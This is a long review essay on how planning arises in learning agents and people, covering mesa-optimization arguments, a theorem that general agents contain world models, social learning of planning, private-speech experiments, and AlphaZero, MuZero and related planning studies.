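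Hubinger and colleagues also argue from compression. Some tasks need a very complex policy, but learning algorithms tend to produce simple solutions. A search procedure can be a short description of a complicated policy, just as a map and a method for reading it may take less space than a list of every route. Both arguments depend on the task being varied, since a driver who only goes to the office can store one route more easily than learn to search. Ruthenis's story about a game with changing levels relies on much the same point.

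*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the compression argument because searching takes computation. A network with unlimited time to compute could always replace a long policy with a short search. A real network has a fixed amount of computation, and whatever it uses for search it can't use to run a better set of direct responses. With five possible actions at each step, there are nearly 10 million sequences of ten steps. A good planner would examine only a few of them, but it would still have to compute more when it acts than a network that recognises the situation and responds. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, doesn't seem to favour short descriptions strongly enough to make up the difference, so the result could be a diffuse collection of heuristics.

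This objection is convincing for small networks that have to respond immediately. One participant in an online exchange made a similar point about early Atari-playing agents. He thought they lacked the computation and depth to plan, and so learned clever heuristics. Another replied that their value functions contained an implicit plan, because an action is valued highly when it makes good actions possible later. But an agent that looks up a stored value predicts nothing when it acts. It uses what it learned earlier about consequences, which isn't planning by the definition used here.

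The objection is weaker when the agent has time to think, or when situations are too varied for any practical set of responses to cover. So the arguments from generalisation and compression give conditions under which training is likely to favour search. They don't show that every reward-trained agent will learn to search, and they give little indication of how early in training search would appear.

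### Agents that learn how to learn

Memory adds another route. Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), an essay from an AI safety company, considers agents whose training adjusts their weights across many tasks, while a memory lets them adapt within each one. Typically, the network receives its past actions and rewards as inputs and keeps its internal state from one attempt to the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning then favours weights that use this record well, so the network comes to run a second learning procedure in its internal activity and can improve at a new task without changing its weights. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, or RL².

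Conjecture argues that these conditions are normal. Many tasks that look like one task are collections of tasks, such as a maze game with a new layout each time, where the agent has to work out which maze it is in and adjust. But an inner learning procedure could adjust by trial and error inside the network, repeating whatever has worked so far in the current maze, without planning.

To explain why planning might follow, Conjecture uses a 2019 analysis by Ortega and colleagues. An agent trained over many tasks should come to approximate this probability:

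$$P(a_t^* \mid h_t) = \int P(a_t^* \mid \theta, h_t)\,P(\theta \mid h_t)\,d\theta$$

Here $a_t^*$ is the best action at time $t$, $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and $\theta$ stands for the hidden facts about the current task, such as the layout of the maze. For each action, the formula adds up the probability that it is the best one in each possible layout, weighted by how probable that layout is. An agent can't go through every layout, but it could imagine a few likely ones, predict what different actions would lead to in each, and choose the action that does best overall. Those steps amount to planning. As Conjecture acknowledges, though, the agent could also learn heuristics that estimate the whole sum at once. The formula describes only the choices a well-trained agent should make, which more than one kind of computation can produce.

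In a discussion of the essay, Byrnes accepted that some planning can arise in this way but doubted that it would ever be good enough to make an AI system dangerous. He expects powerful future systems to have a planning facility that people wrote, though he conceded that evolution produced very capable planners without anyone writing one. The essay's author leaned the other way, suggesting that a learned planner might be better than a written one. The author cited the "Bitter Lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that use more computation tend to beat hand-designed ones. Both described their positions as hunches.

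Evolution is central to gwern's argument too. Natural selection can't model an environment or look ahead, yet it produced people who do both when they play Go. So a training method that doesn't plan can still produce something that does. The example of the network with memory, which changes sides a few trials after the rewarded option switches, is meant to show the same thing on a small scale. In gwern's variation, the network also receives an input showing which option is currently rewarded, and it would learn to change its choice without losing even once. A fixed rule such as "choose the marked side" would do this as well, so evolution remains the stronger example.

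Evolution is good evidence that a reward-driven process can produce a planner without itself planning. It may also favour the view that heuristics come first, since simpler creatures presumably came long before planners. Planning can also give way to fixed responses. Gwern notes that planning uses resources, so if an animal has to relearn the same behaviour in every generation, evolution may eventually make the behaviour innate. An inherited response works without any experience, which even the fastest learner needs.

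### A theorem about general agents

The claim that tasks produce planning has so far rested on plausibility arguments, but a mathematical result now supports part of it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent is reasonably good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its behaviour must contain an accurate model of its environment. For such agents, this rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 view that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour could arise from responding to it directly.

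The proof assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, and the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ never changes. The proof also assumes that the agent always sees the true state and always does the same thing given the same history and goal.

A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, possibly while taking a particular action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose depth is the number of goals in it. An agent may also have alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

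The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Richens and colleagues require only that, for every goal $\psi$ up to some depth $n$,

$$P(\psi \mid \pi, s_0) \ge (1-\delta)\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi', s_0)$$

The left side is the probability that the agent, following its policy $\pi$ from the starting state $s_0$, achieves the goal. The maximum on the right is the same probability for the best possible policy. $\delta$ limits the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of that policy. With $\delta = 0.5$, if the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. The condition sets no requirements for how the agent works or was trained.

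An observer can infer the agent's world model from its choices by giving it either-or goals. Suppose a robot gets through a sticky door on 30% of its pushes, and the observer doesn't know this figure. The observer gives the robot two options. It can turn left first, then push the door ten times and get through at most $k$ times. Or it can turn right first, then push the door ten times and get through more than $k$ times. After each push it returns to the door, which it can always do because every state is reachable. Its first turn shows which option it has chosen.

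| $k$ | Chance of getting through at most $k$ times | Chance of getting through more than $k$ times | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

As the observer raises $k$, a perfect robot switches from right to left at 3. Dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives 0.3, the correct probability. If the robot's success rate may be as low as half the best possible, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. The observer then repeats the procedure for other states, actions and outcomes until the model is complete.

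Let $p$ be the true probability of one such transition and $\hat{p}$ the observer's estimate of it. For any depth $n$ greater than 1, the theorem limits the error:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A goal of ten pushes has depth 21, because each push takes two steps and the opening turn takes one. For the robot with $\delta = 0.5$, the limit is about 0.2, twice the largest error that can occur in the example. When $\delta$ is small and the goals are long, the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$.

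An agent with a poor success rate must still encode an accurate model if it maintains that rate on deep enough goals. For example, a robot that achieved only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1,681 would have to encode the door's 30% to within 5 percentage points. But the error may be large compared with a very small probability, so an imperfect agent needn't learn about unlikely outcomes. The proof uses only a small family of either-or goals, so an agent competent at those alone would contain the model.

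Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on different amounts of experience from random movement. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the strict form of the condition, at least in a small artificial world.

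An agent doesn't need a world model if it has to achieve every goal by the very next step. It can behave perfectly even if no one can infer from its choices how large any transition probability is. For example, a robot choosing between two doors only needs to know which one is more likely to open, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. An agent needs a world model when its goals take several steps, because a good choice then depends on how the probabilities combine.

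Richens and colleagues use this to explain how such models could have arisen in nature. Other theories point to special pressures, such as uncertain food supplies or a complicated social life. If an animal had to get simple navigation choices right without practice, perhaps because a mistake could kill it, that alone would require a model that could support many other abilities. The theorem does not show that any animal's ancestors faced those choices.

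### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see everything around them, as is often true of real agents. For agents that choose at random, the proof needs $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would always achieve at least half the best success rate, yet an observer would learn nothing from its choices. Below that limit, the observer looks for the point at which the agent's preference shifts, and the error still falls roughly with the square root of the depth.

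Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough. An observer can ask an agent either to get through the door several times in a row or to fail several times in a row, and vary the required number of each. For agents that don't randomise, the error then falls faster than in the original theorem, roughly in proportion to $\log n / n$.

The extension to hidden states is surprising because it covers worlds in which every state looks the same to the agent. It works because of the goals used in the proof. An agent can make its opening choice and then move at random, since it will eventually return to the door and push it often enough. Its only real decision is which of two totals is more likely. The goals also refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an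 agent in a world where everything looks alike could be perfect without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, because moving at random would no longer be a good way to reach the door.

### Containing a model and planning with it

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a world model exists in the agent's policy, but doesn't show what the agent uses it for. Suppose an engineer works out the robot's best move for every history and every goal up to some depth, and stores the answers in a table where the robot looks up each move. The robot satisfies the theorem's condition, and an observer could recover the door's 30% from its choices. But it forms no plans and predicts nothing when it acts, so it fails the three-part test.

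Such a table would be too large for most purposes because, according to Cifuentes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth (the exponent itself grows exponentially). An agent with limited memory would have to calculate many of its answers, and on this point the theorem fits well with the compression argument. But the agent could calculate an answer without searching through possible actions. For the door, the robot could use a learned threshold and turn left whenever $k$ is at least 3. Or it could store the figure of 30%, work out both probabilities and compare them, which would be a very simple form of planning. The observer would see the same choices either way.

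The theorem also doesn't specify the order of learning, since it describes an agent that is already competent. Training may have begun with years of reinforced heuristics, or a designer may have built in the world model from the start. An agent whose early responses serve only immediate goals is consistent with the theorem too, because the theorem doesn't require a world model for those goals. Pope and Turner's baby could therefore start by grabbing juice on reflex and need a world model only later, when she has to cross the room for it.

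## The view that planning is learned from other people

A third view is that planning is learned from other people. By the time a child can cross a room for juice, she has spent about a year watching other people fetch things, and she will soon hear them talk about what they are going to do next. In the accounts of Pope and Turner, Byrnes, and Ruthenis, other people do little beyond supplying rewards.

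In *Social agency*, an essay he wrote in January 2023 and published in 2026, Elias Schmied argues that human long-range planning is a collection of separate practices that people learn from one another. He rejects the idea that reflexes generalise into heuristics and heuristics into a planning algorithm, and he doubts that the brain plans through a model of the wider world. He limits his claim to long-range planning and accepts that people have very general skills for dealing with their immediate surroundings. He also admits that he barely knows the relevant fields and has left out most of his usual hedges.

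### The cake that arrives a week later

Schmied's main example is Byrnes's plan to order a prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, for the following week. Schmied likes cake too, but says he has never thought of ordering food a week ahead. He suspects that Byrnes learned to do this from other people, perhaps along with an image of himself as someone who can wait for a treat. On this reading, Byrnes vividly imagines only eating the cake. The rest of the plan is the sentence "if I order food, it will arrive", which he has come to believe.

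Schmied then asks how a brain could learn from its own experience that ordering brings cake, when the cake comes a week after the order. In the example of the drive to work, value had to spread back over only two junctions, but a week contains thousands of actions. If reward instead directly strengthened everything that came before it, phoning the bakery would get no more credit than brushing one's teeth that evening. Many repetitions would separate the two, since people also brush their teeth in weeks without cake, but hardly anyone orders enough cakes to learn this way. Learning by prediction faces the same delay, because the brain would have to check a prediction it made a week earlier. And if Byrnes deduced the result from general knowledge of how the world works, Schmied asks how he acquired that knowledge. Schmied argues that brains never solve credit assignment over such long delays.

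This is a good argument against the idea that eating cake teaches people to order it. It is weaker against Byrnes, who thinks predictive learning builds the world model without needing the reward. People can also combine short predictions into a long one. Someone who has ordered at a café counter knows that ordering brings food, and if a baker says the cake will be ready on Saturday, they know how long to wait.

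The baker's remark is an example of social learning, but it teaches a fact rather than how to plan. The passenger who watched the drive to the office also got her facts from someone else, then used them to plan her own route. Schmied's argument may show that people depend on others for much of what they know about distant consequences, but it doesn't show that they depend on others for the ability to compare those consequences.

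### Copied responses or a copied method

The bolder of the two claims in Schmied's essay about what people copy comes from introspection. When he notices an impulse that looks like long-term planning, he finds only simple patterns triggered by his immediate thoughts. His example is a pupil near the end of school who starts looking at colleges because that is the normal thing to do. Such a pattern is a heuristic, so if all long-range behaviour were like this, people would not make long-range plans.

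The milder claim is that people learn a method of planning from others and then actually use it. Schmied allows for this in his caveats. He describes someone who imagines how a dream job would feel, is motivated by that, and works backwards to the steps needed to get it. He says a kind of general planning is built out of social behaviour in this way. Only this milder claim would explain where planning comes from.

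This view is also closer to the heuristics-first view than Schmied suggests. He thinks people acquire these patterns largely because approval rewards them. So planning still grows out of reinforced responses, but these are social routines instead of a baby's grabs and turns.

His evidence for the bolder claim is thin, and other people who look at their own thinking report something different. He also says that most drug addicts don't make long-term plans to get drugs, although a general planner should serve any strong desire. He gives no data for this, and craving might make people look less far ahead even if they can plan.

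An everyday version of outcome devaluation also counts against this view. Someone who has ordered a cake for a party and then hears that the party is off will usually cancel the order. Schmied could say that cancelling is another copied pattern, but if he needs a new pattern for every such adjustment, a general ability to predict and compare outcomes becomes the simpler explanation.

### How copied habits could come to look purposeful

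Schmied uses cultural selection to explain why people's behaviour serves their goals so well if they mostly copy others. People whose habits happened to serve some goal were more successful and gained status, so others imitated them. After thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of years of this, most of the habits available to copy are useful. A young person who takes on the role of a Silicon Valley founder, for example, picks up a story about pursuing a goal along with many smaller habits that help companies succeed, such as asking for help and pushing people.

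Approval matters here because it can reward almost any behaviour, which gives selection a wide variety of behaviours to act on. Schmied imagines an animal as clever as a human but with less inborn social reward. He guesses that it would get very good at moving around and meeting its needs, but never develop general planning.

Cultural selection also gives him an answer to the objection that somebody must have planned first. Suppose the elders in one village disapprove of anyone who empties the grain store, for reasons unrelated to spring planting. The village has seed when its neighbours have none, and the neighbours copy the custom. Generations later the custom looks like foresight, though nobody foresaw the need for seed. This explains how a custom that provides for the future could spread, but to explain the method of planning, selection would have to work on ways of thinking as well as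 on customs.

In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2019), the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people learn some ways of thinking from other people. Her clearest case is reading. Writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for genes to have evolved a mechanism specialised for reading, yet readers have such a mechanism in their brains. Adults build it in each child by demonstrating, instructing and correcting. A new way of thinking can therefore spread because the people who have it get more students, even if they don't have more children. Heyes thinks children also acquire the mechanisms for language, causal reasoning, episodic memory (memory for particular past events) and even imitation from other people.

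Planning is not on that list. Heyes attributes our larger capacities for general learning and executive control to genetic evolution, and psychologists usually count planning as part of executive control. So she supports the idea that people can inherit a way of thinking from their culture, but assumes a more capable brain at the start than Schmied does.

She also suggests that an ability probably comes from genes if children develop it when their surroundings contain too little information to learn it from, and probably comes from culture if it varies with how much they have learned from other people. Schmied doesn't offer this kind of comparison for long-range planning.

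### From talking aloud to planning ahead

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky described how a child might take over planning from adults. At first an adult directs the child in words. *Task difficulty and private speech in typically developing and at-risk preschool children* gives the example "stop and think". The child then says similar things aloud to herself, which psychologists call private speech, and later says them silently, as inner speech.

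Vygotsky, in *Piaget's theory of the child's speech and thought* (translation of 1986), describes a child who muttered "It's broken", put aside his pencil, took up watercolours and began to paint a streetcar that had been in an accident. The remark changed what he did next. In Vygotsky's experiments, such remarks at first marked the end or a turning point of an activity. Later they moved to the middle and finally to the beginning, where they served to plan the activity.

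Vygotsky and his colleague Alexander Luria knew that some planning comes before speech. In *The Child and his Behavior* (1930), Luria describes apes in Wolfgang Köhler's experiments that held back from grabbing distant fruit, picked up a stick to reach it, and fitted one stick into another when the first was too short. He calls these actions planned and organised. The apes often failed if they couldn't see the stick and the fruit at one glance, so they probably didn't plan far ahead. Human infants also solve simple mechanical problems before they can speak. In *Tool and symbol in child development* (1930), Vygotsky and Luria accept this, but argue that speech then merges with practical thinking and changes its structure.

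Vygotsky and Luria's argument poses a problem for Schmied's bolder claim. They criticise two contemporaries, Shapiro and Guerke, for treating social experience as a supply of ready-made patterns that a child copies and applies. Vygotsky and Luria object that, on this theory, other people give the child's thinking new content but don't change how it works. In their view, a child who has learned to talk to herself can do something new. This supports the milder claim that people learn a method from others.

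### What happens when people can't talk to themselves

Psychologists often study private speech with the Tower of London, a puzzle in which the player moves coloured balls or disks between three pegs, one at a time, to match a target arrangement. In *Private Speech on an Executive Task* (2005), Fernyhough and Fradley gave the puzzle to 46 English children aged five and six. Each child tried four puzzles that needed two to five moves, then four more a week later.

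The children talked to themselves most on puzzles of medium difficulty, though they also talked to the experimenter most on those. On the two-move puzzles, they most often succeeded in silence. On the three- and four-move puzzles, they most often succeeded while talking to themselves about the task, and on the five-move puzzles they most often failed while doing so. Children who guided themselves aloud more also finished faster that day, even after Fernyhough and Fradley controlled for age and general talkativeness, but they did no better a week later. This correlation can't show whether the talking helped.

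In *The Roles of Private Speech and Inner Speech in Planning* (2010), Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough tested whether children use private and inner speech to plan by interfering with both. Thirty children, most of them eight to ten years old, solved one set of puzzles while repeating the word "Monday" once a second, and a matching set while tapping a foot at the same rate. Interfering with speech made no difference to their performance. But video recordings from the tapping condition showed that the children made their first move after about three seconds, however hard the puzzle was, so they had probably planned very little.

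In a second experiment, 30 other children had to say, before touching a puzzle, how many moves it would take, and then demonstrate the moves. This time, the children solved fewer puzzles while saying "Monday" than while tapping. On four-move puzzles, the children who talked to themselves more when they were free to also had a larger drop in performance when they couldn't (a correlation of 0.47). The correlations for puzzles of other lengths were too weak to be reliable.

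The second experiment also relied more on the children's memory, because they had to keep track of moves they had only imagined. Speech may have helped them remember a plan without helping them think of it or judge it. Lidstone and colleagues answer that planning always needs memory, since people must hold unfinished plans in mind while they evaluate them. This is true, but a child could invent a plan without words and then use words to remember it.

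Planning ahead also brought no visible advantage. While tapping, the children in both experiments solved about 67% of the puzzles. Lidstone and colleagues suspect that the first group benefited from getting its puzzles in order of difficulty.

The results for adults are mixed. Wallace, Peng and Williams (2017), in *Interfering with Inner Speech Selectively Disrupts Problem-Solving*, gave 51 young adults a harder version with five disks. They made an average of 4.67 unnecessary moves while repeating "Monday" to block inner speech, and 3.20 while tapping. But 19 of them did no worse while repeating "Monday" than while tapping. Wallace and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which blocking speech did no more harm than a nonverbal distraction.

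Self-directed speech probably helps many people plan, at least when they have to work out several moves in advance. These experiments are much weaker evidence about where the ability came from, because a child who discovered planning alone might still talk herself through a puzzle. The puzzles also take seconds or minutes, and Schmied thinks people can learn without help when feedback comes that quickly. Lidstone and colleagues describe one experiment that is more relevant to the origin of planning, in which preschoolers who had received guidance from an adult were more likely to succeed if they then talked to themselves. But their task was to work out whether two pictures shared a colour or a shape, which takes attention more than planning.

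### The exchange over Schmied's essay

Readers of the essay on Substack questioned the line between short-range and long-range learning. One wrote that a person locked in a room with a deck of cards and the rules of solitaire would surely get better at it. Schmied agreed and said his core argument was that people can learn alone where feedback is quick, and that anything else is intractable.

Another reader suggested how a learner might progress from short plans to longer ones. If the brain's "Reason module" works better than expected on a short plan, the brain will rely on it more and use it for longer plans. Schmied replied that a "Reason module" doesn't sound like a real thing and asked for something more specific. Candidates from the earlier views include Byrnes's inborn planner and a search procedure produced by training. A learner that can already predict and compare over minutes may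 need better knowledge to do the same over weeks, but it doesn't obviously need a new method.

The same reader noted that people keep thinking about a plan while they carry it out, so it is still in mind when the reward comes. Schmied objected that this assumes the plan already exists. He is right about the origin of the first plan, but the reader's point weakens his argument from delay, because once someone has copied a plan, its success a week later can strengthen it.

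Practice can improve a copied method in the same way. A third reader gave the example of chess, where beginners get the idea of looking several moves ahead from others, then find out by playing which ways of doing so work. Schmied can easily accept this. Reward would then act on planning directly, and the beginner wouldn't first need a set of reinforced responses to chess positions.

The hardest case for Schmied came from a reader who had planned a move to the UK by comparing visa routes, working out which day to graduate on, estimating the chance of success from other people's applications, and tailoring the application to how officials seemed to mark them. Schmied answered that much of this knowledge must have stuck because the reader wanted to be a diligent, capable person. He said the need for a visa was at first just words the reader had heard somewhere, and that he himself had often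 heard the name of the Congo's capital but never cared enough to remember it. The reader, who could name the capitals of both Congos, saw no social reason for knowing them and called the explanation an epicycle. Schmied's essay makes the same complaint about theories that treat people as planners with an ever longer list of biases.

Even if Schmied is right about the reader's motives, he has explained only why the reader knew about visas. The reader still formed options, predicted their outcomes and acted on the comparison, which passes the three-part test. Schmied told another commenter that abstract frames like his are important but usually not strictly falsifiable.

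### What the view predicts for a learner trained on human text

The view is easier to test on a system that learns from text, because people write down much of their planning. In his 2026 additions, Schmied says that language models pursue coherent goals, break tasks into parts and think of new options. He attributes this to imitation of human planning patterns, with later training by reward strengthening the right ones. If so, a base model should already be able to produce plans, and reward should mostly select among them. Its planning should also be worse on kinds of problems for which people have written few examples, even when the search is no harder.

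Schmied also thinks planning is much less likely to emerge when the training data don't contain it and training doesn't directly reward it. A network that taught itself to plan over long delays would count against this view, but one that taught itself to plan in a short puzzle game might not, since such games give quick feedback.

One reader drew the opposite lesson from small reasoning models, which can write code although they have room for far fewer heuristics than large ones. The reader thought this suggested a compact core of planning, perhaps little more than a habit of stopping to check one's reasoning. Another reader pointed out that even this habit could be social, because teachers tell children to check their work. Researchers could test these explanations by training two models on the same facts, after removing from one model's text every passage in which somebody plans, weighs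 options or checks their reasoning. If Schmied is right, the model trained without those passages could still state what a visa is and how long one takes to arrive, but would be much worse at working out when to apply.

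## Can a planner choose well before it has learned what is valuable?

A planner needs some way to judge a future it has only partly worked out. Someone deciding whether to apply for a visa in March or April, for example, usually chooses without imagining all the way to the life she wants the visa for. If this judgement has to come from past reward, that is a strong argument for the view that heuristics come first, close to Ruthenis's point that a new search procedure would have nothing to aim at. But a planner could start working without any reinforced responses if something else can supply the judgement.

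### Why blind search is expensive

Suppose a robot in a maze can move in four directions and has to make ten moves. It has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. If only one of them ends in reward and the robot can't tell a good start from a bad one, it will have to imagine about half of them, on average, before it finds the right one. Each extra move multiplies that number by four. Kuperwajs and colleagues give the general formula, which is Kᴺ sequences for K options at each of N steps.

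A rule that left only two sensible moves at each step would cut the number of possible sequences to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But the rule would have to be reliable. If it excluded the right move one time in twenty, the rewarded sequence would remain available through all ten steps only about 60% of the time.

The robot could also save work by judging the places it passes through. If it could tell after five moves whether it was on the right path, it could search the 1,024 possible first halves, keep the right one, and then search 1,024 second halves. If it could tell after every move, it would have to consider at most 40 moves in total, so it would hardly need to plan.

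Chess programmers used to write both the search function and the evaluation function by hand. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces this combination to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same design, as did Stockfish, which won a computer chess championship in 2016. Stockfish judged a position by adding up weighted features, such as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the king. People chose the features and set the weights, with some automatic tuning. Apart from whatever the tuning contributed, these programs planned at a very high level without any reinforced responses of their own.

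### How AlphaZero learns to judge positions

AlphaZero replaces the hand-written knowledge with a neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's weights start at random, so AlphaZero begins its first game with a complete search procedure but no learned knowledge of which positions are good. The rules do let it determine the result whenever its search reaches the end of a game.

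Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows moves that the program has already considered, until it reaches one it hasn't. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the selection rule for MuZero, whose search closely resembles AlphaZero's. In each position $s$, the program follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

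$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b) + c_2 + 1}{c_2}\right)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value that earlier simulations found after this move, on a scale from 0 to 1. $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network assigns to the move before any search. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times simulations have tried the move, and the sum adds these counts over every available move $b$. The constants $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$ control how much weight $P(s,a)$ gets as the counts grow.

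Suppose a program's simulations have passed through a position 100 times. It has tried move A 80 times, with an average value of 0.5, and the network gives A a probability of 0.6. It has tried move B only four times, with an average value of 0.45, and the network gives B a probability of 0.1. A scores about 0.59 and B about 0.70, so the program tries B next, although A has done slightly better so far. If the network had given B a probability of 0.01, B would have scored about 0.48 and the program would have chosen A. The search can therefore neglect a good move for a long time if the network gives it too low a probability.

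When a simulation reaches a new position, the program adds it to the tree, asks the network for its two outputs, and uses the value estimate to update the averages along the path. After the last simulation, it chooses a move according to how often the simulations tried each one. Once the game is over, it adjusts the network to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

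The first term compares the network's estimate $v$ with the actual result $z$. The second compares its move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ with $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, each move's share of the simulations. The third penalizes large weights $\theta$, with $c$ setting how strongly. If the network gave a move 10% and the search gave it 40%, training moves the network's figure towards 40%, and the next search in a similar position starts from the better figure.

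Early in training, search can help mainly near the end of a game, where some simulations reach a checkmate. The network then learns to suggest the winning move there. It also learns from final results roughly which positions tend to win, even when both sides play badly. As its estimates improve, search becomes useful earlier and earlier in the game.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish. It lost none of the 100 games in a match between them, though it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

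In AlphaZero, planning and heuristics develop together. The network's move probabilities are heuristics, since it produces them from features of the position without predicting anything. The network learns them by imitating the program's own searches, so reward doesn't build them the way it builds the baby's grab for juice. The value estimates do come from reward, but they are judgements about positions, and the program can acquire them without first going through a stage of acting on if-then responses.

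### When the program has to learn the rules too

Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero has to search with a learned model of the game, though it is given the legal moves in the current position. Given an internal state and a move, the model returns a new internal state and a predicted reward. The search gets no signal when an imagined game has ended, so it uses the network's value estimate even there. MuZero's first searches have the form of planning, but its predictions and value estimates are both worthless. After training, it matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, so even a planner that starts without useful predictions or value estimates can improve by learning from the rewards it actually receives.

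Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that MuZero played the Atari game Ms. Pacman better with search than without it throughout training. When they removed the search and replaced the training method with a model-free one, the program learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. MuZero learned well even with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions. By the end of training, it also played Atari games well without search, presumably because its network had learned from the search results.

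MuZero scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare, while human testers averaged about 4,750. Two model-free programs scored between 2,000 and 2,500, so some learners could find rewards there without planning. A search can't supply useful judgements if neither it nor the agent ever finds a reward.

### Learning from plans and acting on them

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained modified versions of MuZero to see where planning helped most. The eight tasks included Go, Sokoban, Atari games and the control of simulated bodies. Scores are scaled so that 0% matches an untrained network and 100% matches the full program.

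| How the program used tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Not at all (it looked one step ahead to calculate what to learn) | 46.7% |
| To calculate what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, when it gave the network better examples to imitate and took the program into situations that were more useful to learn from. Searching in the final test added less than ten points, although it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a jointed pendulum. In most tasks, looking two steps ahead during training worked about as well as looking much further.

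Another of their experiments bears more directly on whether planners need good judgement. They gave trained programs a different search, which examined every action in turn and ignored the network's suggestions. Performance collapsed, even when they replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, the program could look at the result of each action and pick the one with the highest estimated value. It did much worse than when it followed the network's suggestion without searching.

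The likely reason is that the program had learned its value estimates from the situations its own policy led to. It had little experience of what followed unusual actions, so it sometimes overrated them badly, and a search that tries every action will find the overrated ones. Accurate prediction was not enough. But the result applies only to searches that stop early and rely on a learned estimate. A search that continued until it reached the goal, or one that took its evaluation from the rules, wouldn't have this problem.

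How much a planner needs learned values may depend on how far it is from the goal. In a small, preliminary experiment, Andrews, Garibbo and colleagues (2025, *Uncovering brain-wide planning strategies with deep RL*) trained MuZero on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. They then reset part of the trained program to random weights to try to imitate brain damage. Without its value estimates, the program did about as well as before when the solution was close or moderately far away, but made roughly ten times as many errors on the furthest puzzles. Without its learned move probabilities, it did more than ten times worse at every distance. In both cases, extra simulations could make up for the loss.

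This fits the maze calculation. A planner that can recognise the goal can do without learned estimates when the goal is near or when it has enough time to search. However, the damaged program kept the world model it had built during ordinary training, so it was still far from untrained.

### Switching planning on late, or starting with it

Two systems from 2026 introduce planning and learned responses in opposite orders. In *Second Thoughts*, Tran and Yu (2026) train agents to control simulated robots and other bodies. Each agent has a world model, a planner, and an actor, which is a network that picks actions quickly. The planner is off for the first 20,000 steps "to allow initial model learning". After that, it turns on once the agent's average reward has risen by less than 5% over the previous 50,000 steps, and it stays on.

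The planner compares 256 possible sequences of eight actions and refines the best ones. The agent follows the resulting plan only if the predicted gain over the actor's own choice is large enough. To set the threshold, it simulates the actor's choice several times and requires a gain of more than twice the standard deviation of the predicted reward. The threshold matters because the planner will favour any action whose results the model overestimates.

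In the final tests, the actor acted without the planner. It succeeded 53% of the time on average across three tasks that require precise handling of objects, compared with 32% when the agent had followed every plan during training and 8% for the unmodified agent that Tran and Yu started from. Versions with an exploration bonus but no planner succeeded 6% to 8% of the time. This agrees with Hamrick and colleagues' finding that planning helps an agent learn, even if the agent later acts without it.

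Tran and Yu also restored 1,800 situations from training and let the agent continue from each one with and without the planner. When the agent followed every plan, it succeeded in 25 attempts that the actor alone would have failed, but failed in 31 that the actor alone would have completed. With the threshold, those numbers were 44 and 13. A planner with an imperfect model can therefore do slightly more harm than good if it always overrides learned responses.

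None of this tests whether the responses have to come first, because Tran and Yu don't report a version without the delay. The delay is also short. On the three precision tasks, the planner was available for 97% of the steps, so it must have turned on almost as soon as the rules allowed. In one comparison, it was available for about half as long and success fell to 16%, but that comparison also changed the amount of planning, not only its timing. To test the order, they would have to vary the delay while keeping the total amount of planning the same.

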